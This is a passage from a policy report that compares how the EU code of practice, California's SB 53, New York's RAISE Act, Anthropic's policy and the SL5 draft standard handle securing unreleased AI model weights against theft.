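That chapter goes further on weights than any American state law discussed here. Besides keeping the register of devices and locations, a developer has to:

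- state which attackers its security is meant to stop, including outside non-state groups and insiders;
- encrypt unreleased weights in storage and while moving them;
- authorise only the people and software that need access, and check these permissions at least every six months;
- strengthen the interfaces to the weights, for example by limiting their output;
- limit the number of people who can reach the weights without going through such an interface;
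- check the backgrounds of people who have or could get access.

The code calls for fewer people with unrestricted access but sets no maximum number of people or copies. A developer could keep 50 registered copies and comply if it protected them all. Omitting these limits is reasonable for a rule that covers very different companies, but a regulator would have to argue about whether 200 people with direct access are too many. The six-month check is also a weak minimum compared with permissions that expire after each task.

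Companies may replace the listed measures with others that achieve the same aims. They must give their safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office, as Stelling and colleagues note. The office can therefore ask about details that would be unwise to publish.

### What the American states require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on disclosure. Large frontier developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from unauthorised changes or transfer by people inside or outside the company. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally. The law does not require a company to delete spare checkpoints, shorten its access list or add a second approver.

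Disclosure can still bind a company, because the law requires the company to follow its own framework. The fine for a violation can reach $1 million, though Stelling and colleagues say it is legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promised to let no more than 20 people copy its weights would take on a legal risk that a competitor promising "appropriate access controls" would avoid. The law may therefore encourage vague promises unless regulators insist on detail. For a company with billions in revenue, a $1 million fine is also small compared with the cost of redesigning its research systems.

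Anthropic keeps its voluntary policy separate from its legal duties. Where a law such as California's SB 53 requires something different, Anthropic says it uses other compliance documents. Breaching the policy therefore does not automatically violate California law.

SB 53 also requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. A spy agency that quietly copied a model would probably cause neither, at least at first. A duty to report every confirmed theft confidentially would do more to fill the gap in the public record. It would also let a regulator compare thefts at companies with long and short access lists, which nobody outside the companies can do now.

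New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Lawmakers amended it to follow California's approach, so it too centres on published frameworks and incident reports. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident in New York, compared with 15 days in most cases under California's law.

| Rule | Fewer copies? | Fewer people? | What the company must disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | No maximum, but a register of locations | Yes for unrestricted access, with no figure | Its safety framework, to the EU's AI Office |
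| California's SB 53 | No | No | A public framework and certain serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | No | No | A public framework and certain serious incidents |
| Anthropic's 2026 policy | No maximum | No maximum | Public risk reports, with redactions |

### Standards that could make the promises specific

A detailed technical standard could give regulators a firmer test than "appropriate" security. The SL5 Task Force's draft, the most ambitious attempt at one, requires a weight enclave to occupy a single facility, with hardware limiting what leaves. This is far more specific about storage than the state laws or Anthropic's policy. An inspector could visit the building and examine its connections without judging whether the company's general approach was reasonable.

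Anthropic's prototypes resemble the draft in using isolated networks with a few controlled connections. If Anthropic publishes its measurements, they could show whether researchers can work under such rules at an acceptable cost. The project did not focus on physical security, so it provides less evidence about whether the arrangement would keep out a state's agents.

Rules about staff are harder to turn into a common standard. Some of RAND's SL5 measures rely on close help from a government. A company cannot give itself access to counterintelligence files, and countries differ in how far employers may investigate employees' finances and families. A standard could more easily start with rules that need no government help, such as a limit on how many people can copy the weights, a second approver for each request and a fixed expiry date for every permission.

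Legislators could not simply require SL5 for every frontier model, because the draft does not cover services offered to the public. A law could first apply the strictest storage rules to unreleased models used for AI research, and set a looser standard for copies that serve customers. The looser standard would still need to address theft carefully, because once a company releases a model, the copies that serve customers may have the same weights as the copy in the enclave.
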